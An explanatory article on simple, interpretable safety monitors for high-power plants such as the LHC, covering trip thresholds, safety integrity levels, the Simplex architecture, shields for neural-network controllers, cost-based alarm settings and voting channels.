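# Simple interpretable models as safety monitors for high-power control systems

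## What a safety monitor does in a high-power plant

A safety monitor is a device or program that watches a system and raises an alarm or stops the system when it detects danger. Particle accelerators, fusion experiments, power grids and nuclear reactors need this protection because each holds or carries enough energy to destroy its own equipment, sometimes within milliseconds. The monitor is often much simpler than the machinery around it. It may be a threshold on one measurement, a straight line that divides safe readings from dangerous ones, or a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision). Rules like these are interpretable models, meaning that a person can read and check the whole rule.

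The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva, illustrates the energies involved. Its operator, the European particle physics laboratory CERN, switched it off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030. Two proton beams circled the ring in opposite directions. According to CERN's *LHC the guide* (2018), each beam at its design energy held about 350 megajoules (MJ), as much as a 400-tonne train travelling at 150 km/h and enough to melt around 500 kg of copper. *Obtaining a Record Luminosity Production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025*, by Wenninger, Buffat and colleagues, reports that one beam reached 470 MJ in 2025.

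According to slides by Zerlauth, of CERN, 0.005% of the beam's energy, or roughly 18 kilojoules, is enough to damage a magnet. A thousandth of that, about 18 joules, makes a magnet quench, which means it stops superconducting and the machine loses hours of running time. The magnets are dangerous even with no beam in the ring. In 2008 a fault in a magnet circuit put the new collider out of action for a year, according to Obermair's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Fault Prediction for CERN Energy Frontier Colliders* (2024). Zerlauth says 600 MJ escaped.

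### Plant, controller and monitor

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the physical system being controlled, here the ring with its magnets and beams. The controller is the equipment and software that reads sensors and adjusts currents, valves or voltages to steer the plant. The safety monitor also reads sensors, but it only decides whether to let the plant keep running or to trip it. A trip automatically stops the plant or puts it in a safe state, where it can stay without harm. An LHC beam was made safe by sending it down a 700-metre transfer line into a block of graphite, the only part of the machine that could withstand the full beam. Some plants cannot simply stop, so the monitor may instead hand control to a simple, well-tested fallback controller.

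About 4,000 detectors around the LHC measured particles that leaked from the beams. Electronics compared each reading with a limit and requested a beam dump when a reading exceeded it. Morales (2023), in *BLM thresholds and beam losses for protons and ions*, gives the rule for the limits:

applied threshold(E, t) = master threshold(E, t) × monitor factor

E is the beam energy and t the duration of the loss, so a short burst and a slow leak have different thresholds. Detectors in one family share a master threshold, and each detector has its own factor. With 32 energy levels, 4,000 detectors have about 128,000 thresholds, before counting the different durations. That is too many for people to check one by one, but the comparison fits on one line, and the grouping into families means they only have to check a set of master tables and one factor per detector.

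Magnets then pushed the beam out of the ring within three turns, or less than 0.3 milliseconds. The interlocks between detector and dump needed an active signal to keep the beam circulating, so a broken cable also triggered a dump (CERN Courier, *Machine protection*, 2013). A misfiring injection or extraction magnet can throw the beam off course within a single turn, about 90 microseconds, and no system could detect that and dump the beam in time. CERN relied on absorber blocks close to the beam to protect against those failures.

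### Why the monitor stands apart from the controller

The process industries (oil, gas and chemicals) have a standard form of this arrangement, the safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors that detect when a temperature, pressure or flow passes a preset limit, a logic solver that determines the response, and final elements, often valves, that act on the plant. For example, a temperature sensor on a vessel sends its reading to a logic solver, which shuts the valve on the heating fluid if the vessel gets too hot. These parts are used only for protection. The ordinary control system has its own sensors, computers and valves, even where both systems share a control room.

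A stuck thermometer shows why. Suppose it reads 60 °C for ever while the vessel heats up. A controller with only this reading to go on keeps heating, and a monitor with the same input has no reason to trip. One fault has caused the danger and disabled the protection against it. With a second thermometer, two things have to fail together. (Two thermometers of the same make in the same pipe may well do so, which is why separation on a wiring diagram does not guarantee independence.)

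Separation also reduces what an assessor has to examine. Engineers retune controllers often, and if protection ran in the same program, the assessor would have to check it again after every change. With a separate monitor, the assessor can concentrate on a small device that seldom changes, without having to work out what the controller might do in every circumstance.

For a modern controller, that second question may have no practical answer. *Highlights from the LHC* (Timko, Bradu and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback algorithms that controlled the beams' orbit and the length of the proton bunches. Other automatic logic kept the collision rate steady by varying the offset between the beams, their size at the collision points and, from 2025, the crossing angle. Engineers may understand each loop well on its own, but it is harder to understand how the loops behave together, because the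 action of one disturbs the others. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and thirty components with two modes each have more than a billion joint settings.

Other controllers contain an optimiser, a program that computes each action by minimising some quantity, such as fuel use or distance from a target. The assessor has no short formula linking readings to actions, and a slight change in the readings can make the optimiser choose a quite different action. Learned components are also hard to assess. A neural network trained on past runs, for example, has a fixed formula, but that formula may contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers that mean nothing individually. Testers can try many conditions on any of these controllers, but not every possible condition.

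### Missed events and false trips

A monitor can fail to act in time on a real danger (a missed event) or stop the plant when there is no danger (a false trip). The LHC's protection system executed around 1,500 beam dumps above injection energy between 2010 and 2013. About 14% of them, some 210, began with a failure inside the protection system, and CERN Courier calls these "false" dumps. Other dumps are harder to classify. About 20 times a year, dust particles entered the beam and caused losses above the limits, so the system dumped the beams. Some of those losses might have died away harmlessly, but once the beams are dumped, no one can observe whether they would have.

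Two rates describe the monitor's errors. The true positive rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor trips; the rest are missed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it trips. Many models produce a danger score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the monitor trips. For example, a hypothetical monitor might score four past dangerous cases 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five past harmless cases 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0.

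| Trip if the score exceeds | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also causes more unnecessary shutdowns. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the model in one number. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. The four dangerous and five harmless cases form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The dangerous cases' scores of 9 and 8 are each higher than all five harmless scores, 6 is higher than four of them, and 3 is higher than three. The model therefore ranks 17 of the 20 pairs correctly, an AUC of 85%, compared with 50%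 for guessing.

The AUC is convenient for comparing models but a poor basis for accepting a monitor. A monitor runs at a single threshold, while the AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in a plant. The AUC also does not reflect how rare dangerous cases are. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches every dangerous case with a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false trips for each real event.

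### Failure on demand

Safety engineers call each occasion on which the plant needs its monitor a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the monitor does not act when one occurs. The international standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that rarely face demands, the levels correspond to the following bands of this probability.

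| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose the level, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the protective function and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. The function must be reliable enough to bring the first rate down to the second. For functions that have to work continuously, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. The LHC's dumping system acted more than once a day on average, so the low-demand table would be a poor fit for it.

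A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, not to software alone, but software errors still count toward it. A learned model that detects 99% of dangerous events, an excellent score in much of machine learning, puts the chain at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 even if every sensor and valve works perfectly. SIL 4 requires at least a hundred times fewer failures, and a developer would need a very large number of test demands to demonstrate this by statistics alone.

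### Readable, explained and proved correct

With so few real events to test on, engineers look for other reasons to trust a monitor, such as being able to read its decision rule. Obermair gives a one-line rule for artificial signals of 120 points each, which reports a fault if the average of points 50 to 70 exceeds 6.5. Anyone can apply this rule by hand, and an expert can judge whether a high average in that stretch is a plausible sign of a fault.

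A small decision tree takes a little longer. Here is an invented one for a water-cooled magnet, with four questions and five endings, or leaves:

- Is the water flow below 20 litres a minute?
  - Yes: is the current above 100 amperes?
    - Yes: trip.
    - No: keep running.
  - No: is the coil hotter than 80 °C?
    - Yes: trip.
    - No: is the coil warming by more than 2 °C a second?
      - Yes: trip.
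      - No: keep running.

When the flow is low and the current is 90 amperes, the tree never uses the coil temperature, so the magnet keeps running even at 150 °C. Moving the temperature test to the top of the tree fixes this. The tree's readability made the mistake easy for a careful reader to find, but did not prevent it, and a hurried reader could have missed it. Trees also become harder to read as they grow, and no one can keep a tree with five thousand leaves in mind, even though it uses the same kind of rule.

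A post hoc explanation is an account, produced afterwards by a second method, of why an opaque model gave its output. If a model labels a signal faulty, the second method might highlight the part of the signal that most influenced the label, or show a similar faulty signal for comparison. This can help an expert, but the model remains opaque and the explanation can be wrong. Obermair notes that many such explanations are also local, meaning that they account for one output and do not carry over to others.

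Proving a model correct means showing mathematically that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. The model does not have to be readable, and mathematicians can prove limited properties of this kind for some neural networks. A proof does not guarantee safety, because the requirement may leave out a hazard. For example, one can prove that the tree above trips whenever the flow is below 20 litres a minute and the current is above 100 amperes, but the overheated magnet keeps running because this requirement does not cover it. If the requirement is instead that the magnet must trip whenever the coil exceeds 80 °C, the attempted proof fails and shows that the tree misses this case.

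Reading a rule is a way to check whether it makes physical sense, and Obermair argues that accelerators need this check because each kind of fault is too rare for statistical tests alone to validate a predictor. The methods already in use at CERN work reliably because they monitor fault indicators that experts have checked. In the same thesis, however, the simpler models were less accurate on a test of 100 artificial signals, half of them faulty. The one-line threshold classified 78% correctly, a straight-line boundary on two averages classified 89% correctly, and a five-layer neural network, which Obermair counts as not interpretable, classified all of them correctly.

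The network may have earned its perfect score partly by memorizing signals, since it had about 11,000 parameters to fit 100 signals and Obermair describes no separate test signals. Even so, the threshold misclassified 22% of signals, and on a real machine each error would be a missed event or a false trip. When is a small readable model still the better monitor, and what does the operator give up by choosing it?

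## How a simple monitor supervises a complex controller

A simple monitor can supervise a complex controller by checking whether the plant is still in a condition from which a simple fallback controller could recover it. This is easier than judging whether the complex controller is working correctly. As long as the plant is in such a condition, the complex controller may issue any command. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which works on this principle.

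Simplex was designed to help factories whose control software nobody dared to change. In one example, researchers had found a way to raise a plant's yield and quality, but the line manager refused to adopt it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had halted production. The usual protection was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority, but this does nothing against a design error that every copy contains. It also makes upgrades awkward, because the old copies outvote a new version installed on a minority of the machines, while a faulty new version on the majority brings the whole system down. With Simplex, engineers could put new software in charge of a running plant and have simpler software take over if the new software failed.

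### One control cycle

A Simplex system has a complex main controller, a simple fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. In each control cycle, often a fraction of a second, they work as follows:

1. Sensors measure the state of the plant, meaning the temperatures, speeds, currents and other quantities that determine what it can do next.
2. The main controller computes a command from these readings, and the fallback controller computes its own.
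3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still recover the plant after one more cycle under the main controller's command.
4. If it could, the switch sends the main controller's command to the plant. If not, the switch sends the fallback controller's command.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify runs first. A verified wrapper stops it from adding, deleting or changing items, and a short check then goes through the output once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program has errors.

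Control commands are harder to check than sorted lists because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes rejecting any command that might make the plant unstable and allowing the rest, including poor ones. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

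This design protects the plant only if the simple parts keep working when the complex part fails. Sha therefore requires that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always runs on time. Otherwise, a faulty main controller could disable its own monitor by overwriting shared memory or using up the processor's time.

### Why a simple core can beat several complex versions

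Another way to guard against software errors is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, argued that the effort is better spent on one small, reliable core. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the article, lists the assumptions: complexity breeds faults, extra effort removes faults with diminishing returns, and every budget is finite. A simple formula that fits them is

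R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the chance that the software runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Complexity here means how many cases someone has to check to verify the program.

In this example, k, t and the full controller's complexity are all 1, and the project has 10 units of effort. One team using all 10 units produces software with a reliability of e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If three teams get a third each, every version has a reliability of e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. The table compares ways to divide the 10 units, assuming that the versions fail independently and that the check requires no effort.

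| How the project spends 10 units | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One complex version | 90.5% |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 83.3% |
| Three complex versions tried in turn, with a perfect check on each result | 98.3% |
| One complex version and one ten times simpler, 5 units each, with a perfect check | 99.6% |
| The same pair, with a check that misses one wrong result in ten | 97.9% |
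| The simple version alone | 99.0% |

Pairing a simple core with the complex controller is the most reliable design only if the check on the controller's results is good. If the check misses one wrong result in ten, the pair is less reliable than the simple core alone. An operator who cared only about reliability would lose little by dropping the complex controller, which is kept for its performance.

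Voting does better than the table suggests when the budget is large. Above about 22 units of effort, three voting versions fail less often than a single one, and at 100 units they fail 0.26% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the single version. A stronger objection to voting is that this calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and Foo points out that no method can ensure this. Programmers who work from the same specification can easily make the same mistake.

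### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a heater must never exceed 100 °C. Its temperature can rise by at most 5 °C per second, and 2 seconds pass between a measurement and the moment when cutting the power takes effect. In that time the temperature can rise by 10 °C, so the monitor has to act at

100 − 5 × 2 = 90 °C

The 2 seconds must cover every delay, including the sensor's response, the relay's switching time and the time heat keeps flowing out of the element after the power is off. If the monitor reads the sensor only every half second, the temperature could pass 90 °C just after one reading and reach 92.5 °C by the next, so the threshold has to drop to 87.5 °C. A sensor that may read 1 °C too low brings it down further, to 86.5 °C. A heater that normally runs at 88 °C would then trip the monitor in ordinary use, and the engineer would need a faster relay, a better sensor or a cooler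 process.

One fixed threshold is enough here because the worst rate of rise is always the same. For a moving vehicle, the margin depends on the speed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a small simulated rover whose fallback controller starts by braking as hard as it can. The rover decelerates at a = 1.6 m/s², so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. The rule adds 0.21 metres for clearance and for blind spots between the sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover must be at least 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle, and at half that speed 0.26 metres is enough. The monitor simulates each command one step ahead and switches to the fallback controller if the command would bring the rover too close to an obstacle.

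### The recoverable set

The rover's rule defines a recoverable set, a set of states from which the fallback controller can always keep the plant safe. The set contains no unsafe states, and once the plant is inside it, the fallback controller keeps it there. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the plant leaves this set. Foo compares waiting until the plant reaches the safety limit to trying to stop a car just before it hits a wall.

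When a plant has several variables, engineers can use an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) as the recoverable set. Let x be the list of the variables' deviations from the desired operating point. The plant is inside the ellipsoid if

x′Px ≤ 1

where P is a symmetric matrix, a square table of fixed numbers, and x′ is x written as a row. Take a different heater, with an operating point of 70 °C and a fallback controller that can also cool. Let x₁ be the temperature's deviation from 70 °C and x₂ its rate of change in °C per second, and suppose that the rule comes out as

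x₁²/900 + x₂²/36 ≤ 1

When the temperature is 90 °C and rising by 3 °C per second, the left side is 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69, and the main controller stays in control. If the temperature is rising by 5 °C per second instead, the left side is 0.44 + 0.69 = 1.13, and the fallback controller takes over. A steady 100 °C gives exactly 1, so the ellipse just touches the safety limit.

To find P, engineers need a model of how the plant behaves under the fallback controller. In the simplest case the model is linear: the next state is Ax, where the matrix A combines the plant's own behaviour with the fallback controller's response. P then has to meet two conditions:

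- **The plant moves inward.** The matrix A′PA − P must be negative definite, which means that x′Px shrinks at every step until the plant is back at its operating point. A plant that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore stays inside.
- **The ellipsoid respects every safety limit.** If a limit has the form c′x ≤ 1, this requires c′P⁻¹c ≤ 1.

Many matrices meet both conditions, so engineers pick the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. If they solve for P⁻¹ instead of P, both conditions become linear matrix inequalities, a kind of constraint that standard software handles efficiently. An assessor can check a proposed P against the two conditions without repeating the search, and checking it is much easier than finding it.

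The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks, as the first heater did. Phan and colleagues list three ways to provide it. Engineers can shrink the set by the furthest the state can move in one step, simulate the proposed command for one step, or compute every state the plant could reach in that step.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. Topcu, Packard and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation*, give a method for plants with polynomial equations and parameters known only within bounds. In chemical processes, which often lack a precise model, engineers may have to map the recoverable set by experiment, according to Foo. The rule would have the same form, but it would rest on tests instead of a proof.

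### Supervising learned controllers

Simplex is attractive for neural networks because verifying their properties can be slow. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) cites an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which some properties took more than 100 hours to verify. A monitor that checks only where a command would take the plant does not require verifying the network, even after engineers retrain it.

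In earlier Simplex designs, the main controller stayed off after a takeover until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues designed a version that returns control automatically and retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the fallback controller runs the plant. During that time, the network keeps proposing commands, a simulation computes what each would have done, and the training program penalizes those that the monitor would have rejected.

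The rover's monitor took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, the network issued an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it issued an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The retrained network still needed its monitor, because 8 bad runs in 1,000 would be far too many for a plant that one bad command can wreck.

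They also found that a monitor can impair the training of the network it protects. In a pendulum-balancing task, one group of networks trained on the fallback controller's commands whenever the monitor rejected their own. Without the monitor, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that trained on their own rejected commands, with a heavy penalty for each, issued none. The first group had probably never learned which commands to avoid, because its training data contained only safe ones.

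A program shield combines the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller in a few lines of code. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, generate such programs automatically. Their shield for a simulated four-rotor drone uses its tilt angle η and the angle's rate of change ω:

safe command = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from the safe command by more than 0.59, the shield sends the safe command instead. An older method's shield for the same drone needs a polynomial with 15 terms. A 2025 revision of the paper compares the two methods on eight simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each.

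| Average over eight systems | Network alone | Older polynomial shield | New linear shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations per 1,000 runs | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions per 1,000 runs | none | 473 | 313 |
| Added running time | none | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | none | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |

The added times are totals, but an engineer judging whether a shield is quick enough for a fast plant would need the longest delay in a single control step.

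The loss of performance was a bigger drawback. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average to reach a steady state, the shielded networks took 23.6, and the shields' one-line linear formulas took 25.1 on their own. By this measure, supervision removed most of the networks' advantage over the formulas. This is surprising because the shields intervened only about once every three runs.

The zero violations are also weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues use a linear model estimated from the system's behaviour to prove that the linear formula is safe when it runs the system alone. But the network may depart from the safe command at every step by up to a threshold (0.59 for the drone) that they tune in trial runs. A poorly chosen threshold can be worse than no shield. With randomly chosen thresholds, the shielded systems averaged 117 violations per 1,000 runs, against 79 for the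 networks alone.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes applying Simplex to controllers that include foundation models, such as large language and vision models. A foundation model helps turn camera images and other readings into an explicit description of the surroundings, with named objects and their positions. A monitor checks safety conditions against this description and can correct a single command or hand over to a verified controller that brakes, hovers or aborts the task. The proposal is a research agenda without measurements, so it is still unknown whether such a monitor would catch enough of a foundation model's errors.

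### Where the scheme is weakest

**There may be no safe state.** An insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so its fallback controller can only switch the pump off. Phan and colleagues' monitor therefore rejects any dose that would later push blood sugar below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off. In their simulation, a deliberately undertrained network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But this rule guards only against low blood sugar, and a diabetic patient cannot go without insulin for long. Power grids have a similar problem, because switching one off causes the blackout the operator wants to prevent. Designers usually respond by using a fallback controller that keeps the system running, as on the Boeing 777, and handing over to it early. If no controller can recover the system, no switching rule will help, and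 the protection has to be physical, like the absorber blocks that guarded the LHC against single-turn failures.

**The recoverable set may be too small.** Foo replies that designers give the fallback controller the widest stable range they can, so it should not restrict the main controller. But the slow shielded networks suggest that restrictions can matter in practice. The shape of the set can also be a problem. If each variable has an upper and a lower limit, the largest ellipsoid inside those limits covers 79% of the allowed states with two variables, 8% with six and 0.25% with ten. A monitor that uses this ellipsoid with ten variables would reject nearly all allowed states, even if every one of them were recoverable.

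One remedy is to design the fallback controller with the size of the set in mind. In *An LMI based method for safety controller design*, Spångéus and Karström (1999) wrote that engineers in industry often designed such controllers ad hoc, and proposed a systematic method based on linear matrix inequalities. In *On Enlarging Backward Reachable Sets via Zonotopic Set Membership*, Han, Rizaldi and colleagues choose the controller to enlarge the set for linear plants. Zheng and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to compute what the plant could do next while the plant is running. This can allow more freedom than a fixed ellipsoid, but the monitor then contains a program that is harder to check and must finish within the control cycle.

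The monitor may read the same faulty sensors as the controller. If a shared thermometer sticks at 70 °C, the ellipsoid rule fails too, because x′Px stays near zero however hot the second heater gets. Phan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both controllers receive the full state of the plant. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, faced this problem in a laboratory where a vision system located moving cars, which sometimes collided. The revised system located them correctly at least 99% of the time and reported a confidence level for each position, so that a car could stop when its position was uncertain.

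Xiang addresses the related problem of monitoring quantities that no sensor measures. A program running alongside the plant computes upper and lower bounds on these quantities from the available measurements, and a monitor can act when a bound reaches the limit. The bounds rely on correct measurements, so they do not protect against a broken sensor.

Foundation models make a shared error more likely, because the description that the monitor checks may also come from a network. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the description omits a pedestrian, so every later check can be logically correct and still be wrong about the street. They want each item in the description to include its uncertainty and origin. That helps when the network's uncertainty estimate is good, but a network can also be wrong while reporting low uncertainty, so the monitor still needs its own sensor.

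**Switching back and forth can do harm.** It may cause damage that the recoverable set does not account for, such as valve wear or metal fatigue from repeated heating and cooling. If the set is correct, repeated switching does not take the plant outside it, because the monitor applies the same test every time. The standard remedy is to make the rule for returning control stricter than the rule for taking it away. The first heater's monitor could cut the power at 90 °C and restore it only below 80 °C. At top speed, the rover's fallback controller takes over 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The main controller gets control back only at 0.81 metres, which guarantees it at least four more steps before another takeover. For the insulin pump, Phan and colleagues simulate the network ten steps ahead and return control only if the monitor would accept every command.

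These rules limit how often the plant switches, but they do not show why the main controller failed. If a broken part or a programming error caused the takeover, the same failure may recur as soon as the main controller resumes. Where each takeover strains expensive equipment, it may be better to keep the older rule and leave the main controller off until a person finds the cause.

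## What a monitor costs: missed events, false trips, computing and upkeep

A false trip loses running time and wears equipment, and a missed event may destroy the equipment. With a rough estimate of what each would cost in money, an operator can work out how probable danger has to be before tripping the plant is cheaper than letting it run.

### Where to set the alarm

Let p be the probability that the plant is in danger, C_F the cost of a false trip and C_M the cost of a missed event. Tripping is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)C_F. Letting the plant run is a mistake with probability p, at an average cost of pC_M. Tripping is cheaper if (1 − p)C_F < pC_M, which rearranges to

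p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed event costs 99 times as much as a false trip, the monitor should trip whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Most of its trips may then be false, but tripping at this threshold still lowers the operator's expected cost.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule and warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines. A justified trip also stops the plant, so C_M is the cost of a missed event minus the cost of a justified trip. Suppose any trip costs one day of production and an accident costs two. Then C_M is one day and the alarm threshold should be 50%. Forgetting to subtract the cost of the justified trip would put C_M at two days and the threshold at 33%.

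The formula requires a probability, which a temperature threshold does not provide. If the records contain enough real events, engineers can estimate the probability by counting how often readings at each level came before one. Many learned models output a number between 0 and 1, but it may be a poor estimate of the probability. Elkan gives the example of the naive Bayes classifier, which treats all features as independent. It tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he recommends choosing its threshold by testing candidates on real data.

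Rare dangers cause a further distortion. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, because a realistic sample would contain hardly any danger. In the plant the proportions are different, and the model's output needs a correction. Elkan's version is easiest to use with odds:

true odds = model's odds × (odds of danger in the plant / odds of danger in the training data)

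If such a model gives a 90% chance of danger (odds of 9 to 1) and one case in 10,000 in the plant is dangerous, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. That is far below the 1% alarm level. The model's output would have to exceed 99% to justify a trip. The correction also assumes that dangerous cases in the plant look like those in the training data.

If the training data has realistic proportions and one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a tree that never trips is right 99.99% of the time. Elkan warns that standard pruning, which removes branches that seem to add little accuracy, can reduce a tree to this useless rule. Some power-grid studies therefore weight missed events and false trips unequally when choosing a tree.

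A monitor should trip at a higher temperature when the event is rarer and at a lower one when missing the event is more costly. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision rule depends only on the probability times the cost for one class, divided by the same product for the other. If an event becomes ten times rarer and ten times as costly to miss, the trip temperature should not change.

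### False trips when danger is rare

A monitor that decides 50 times a second makes 4.32 million decisions a day. If one harmless reading in 10,000 sets it off, it causes 432 false trips a day, or one every 200 seconds. A plant that takes an hour to restart would have fewer trips, but only because it would be shut down most of the time. Suppose the plant faces one real danger a year. Even a monitor that never missed would cause 157,680 false trips for each accident it prevented, so it would be worth having only if one accident did more harm than that many false trips. To keep false trips to one a month, the false-trip rate has to be below about 1 in 130 million decisions.

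One way to reduce false trips is to wait for two alarms in a row, which delays the trip by 20 milliseconds. If successive errors were independent, this would cut the rate to 1 in 100 million, or one false trip every 23 days. The real gain is smaller because a burst of noise or a drifting sensor can spoil hundreds of readings in a row. For the same reason, 432 false alarms may arrive in a few bursts and cause far fewer than 432 separate trips.

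The Spallation Neutron Source, a high-power proton accelerator, fires 60 pulses a second. In *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators* (2023), Rajput, Schram and colleagues trained neural networks to predict its errant pulses from the normal-looking pulses just before them. Operators and other experts set the highest acceptable false positive rate at 0.1%, and at that rate the best network caught 33% of the errant pulses.

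False alarms on 0.1% of pulses add up to about 5,200 a day. *Protection of Accelerator Hardware* (2016) reports 10 to 15 errant beam events a day at the same machine. If that rate still held, the network would catch three to five of them, with 1,000 to 1,600 false alarms for each. That many false alarms would be acceptable if each cancelled only the next pulse, since 1,600 pulses are less than half a minute of beam. If each alarm stopped the machine for a minute, one day's false alarms would add up to 86 hours of downtime.

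A missed event also does little harm here, because the accelerator already has a monitor that compares the beam current at two points and stops the beam when too much is lost between them. Its protection system acts on errant beam within 10 to 25 microseconds. A predictor that misses two events in three is acceptable with a dependable monitor behind it, but would be a very poor safety monitor on its own.

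### Several channels and a vote

Operators can also change the balance between missed events and false alarms by installing several channels, each with its own sensor and decision unit, and combining their outputs by vote. Let q be the chance that one channel misses a real event and s its chance of a false alarm on a given day. If the channels fail independently and both chances are small, the following approximations hold. The examples use q = 1/100 and s = 1/1,000, and count two false alarms on the same day as simultaneous.

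| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a miss | Example | Chance of a false trip per day | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | q | 1 in 100 | s | 1 in 1,000 |
| One out of two | q² | 1 in 10,000 | 2s | 1 in 500 |
| Two out of two | 2q | 1 in 50 | s² | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two out of three | 3q² | 1 in 3,300 | 3s² | 1 in 330,000 |

A one-out-of-two system misses an event only when both channels miss it, but either channel can shut the plant down by mistake. A two-out-of-three system has fewer missed events and fewer false trips than a single channel. It fails only when two channels fail together, and the factor of 3 arises because three channels form three pairs. It needs three sets of sensors, wiring and periodic tests.

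A shared cause of failure, such as a faulty batch of sensors or one technician's wrong calibration, spoils these figures. Let β be the share of failures that strike every channel at once. The chance that a one-out-of-two system misses an event is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β at 10%, the pair's chance of missing an event is roughly 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000, which drops it from the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 to SIL 2. A two-out-of-three arrangement does slightly worse, at about 1 in 800. Adding more channels hardly helps, because the chance can't fall below βq. Shared false alarms likewise set a floor of βs on false trips.

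β is close to 1 for mistakes in a decision tree that all three channels run, as it is for identical copies of a faulty control program. Engineers can lower β by using channels that measure different quantities or apply different rules.

### Arithmetic per decision

The next table compares models that take 20 features. The forest combines the outputs of 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep. The neural network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output.

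| Model | Work per decision | Thresholds or weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one feature | 1 comparison | 1 |
| Linear rule | 20 multiplications, 19 additions, 1 comparison | 21 |
| Tree, four questions deep | up to 4 comparisons | up to 15 |
| Forest | up to 1,000 comparisons, 99 additions | up to 102,300 |
| Neural network | 3,550 multiplications and about as many additions | 3,651 |

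Each layer of the network needs as many multiplications as its number of inputs times its number of outputs. The forest does less arithmetic than the network because each decision follows only one path through each tree, but it can need far more storage.

Whether 3,550 multiplications matter depends on the hardware. Many factories run their protection on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a repeating cycle. *Computation Offloading at Field Level* (2021) found, in tests on two Siemens controllers, that the cycle time grew in proportion to the number of added calculations, and that too many of them put the controller into a stop state. Thresholds, linear rules and small trees add almost nothing to the cycle, but a forest or a network lengthens it, and the engineer has to account for the longer cycle in the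 safety margin.

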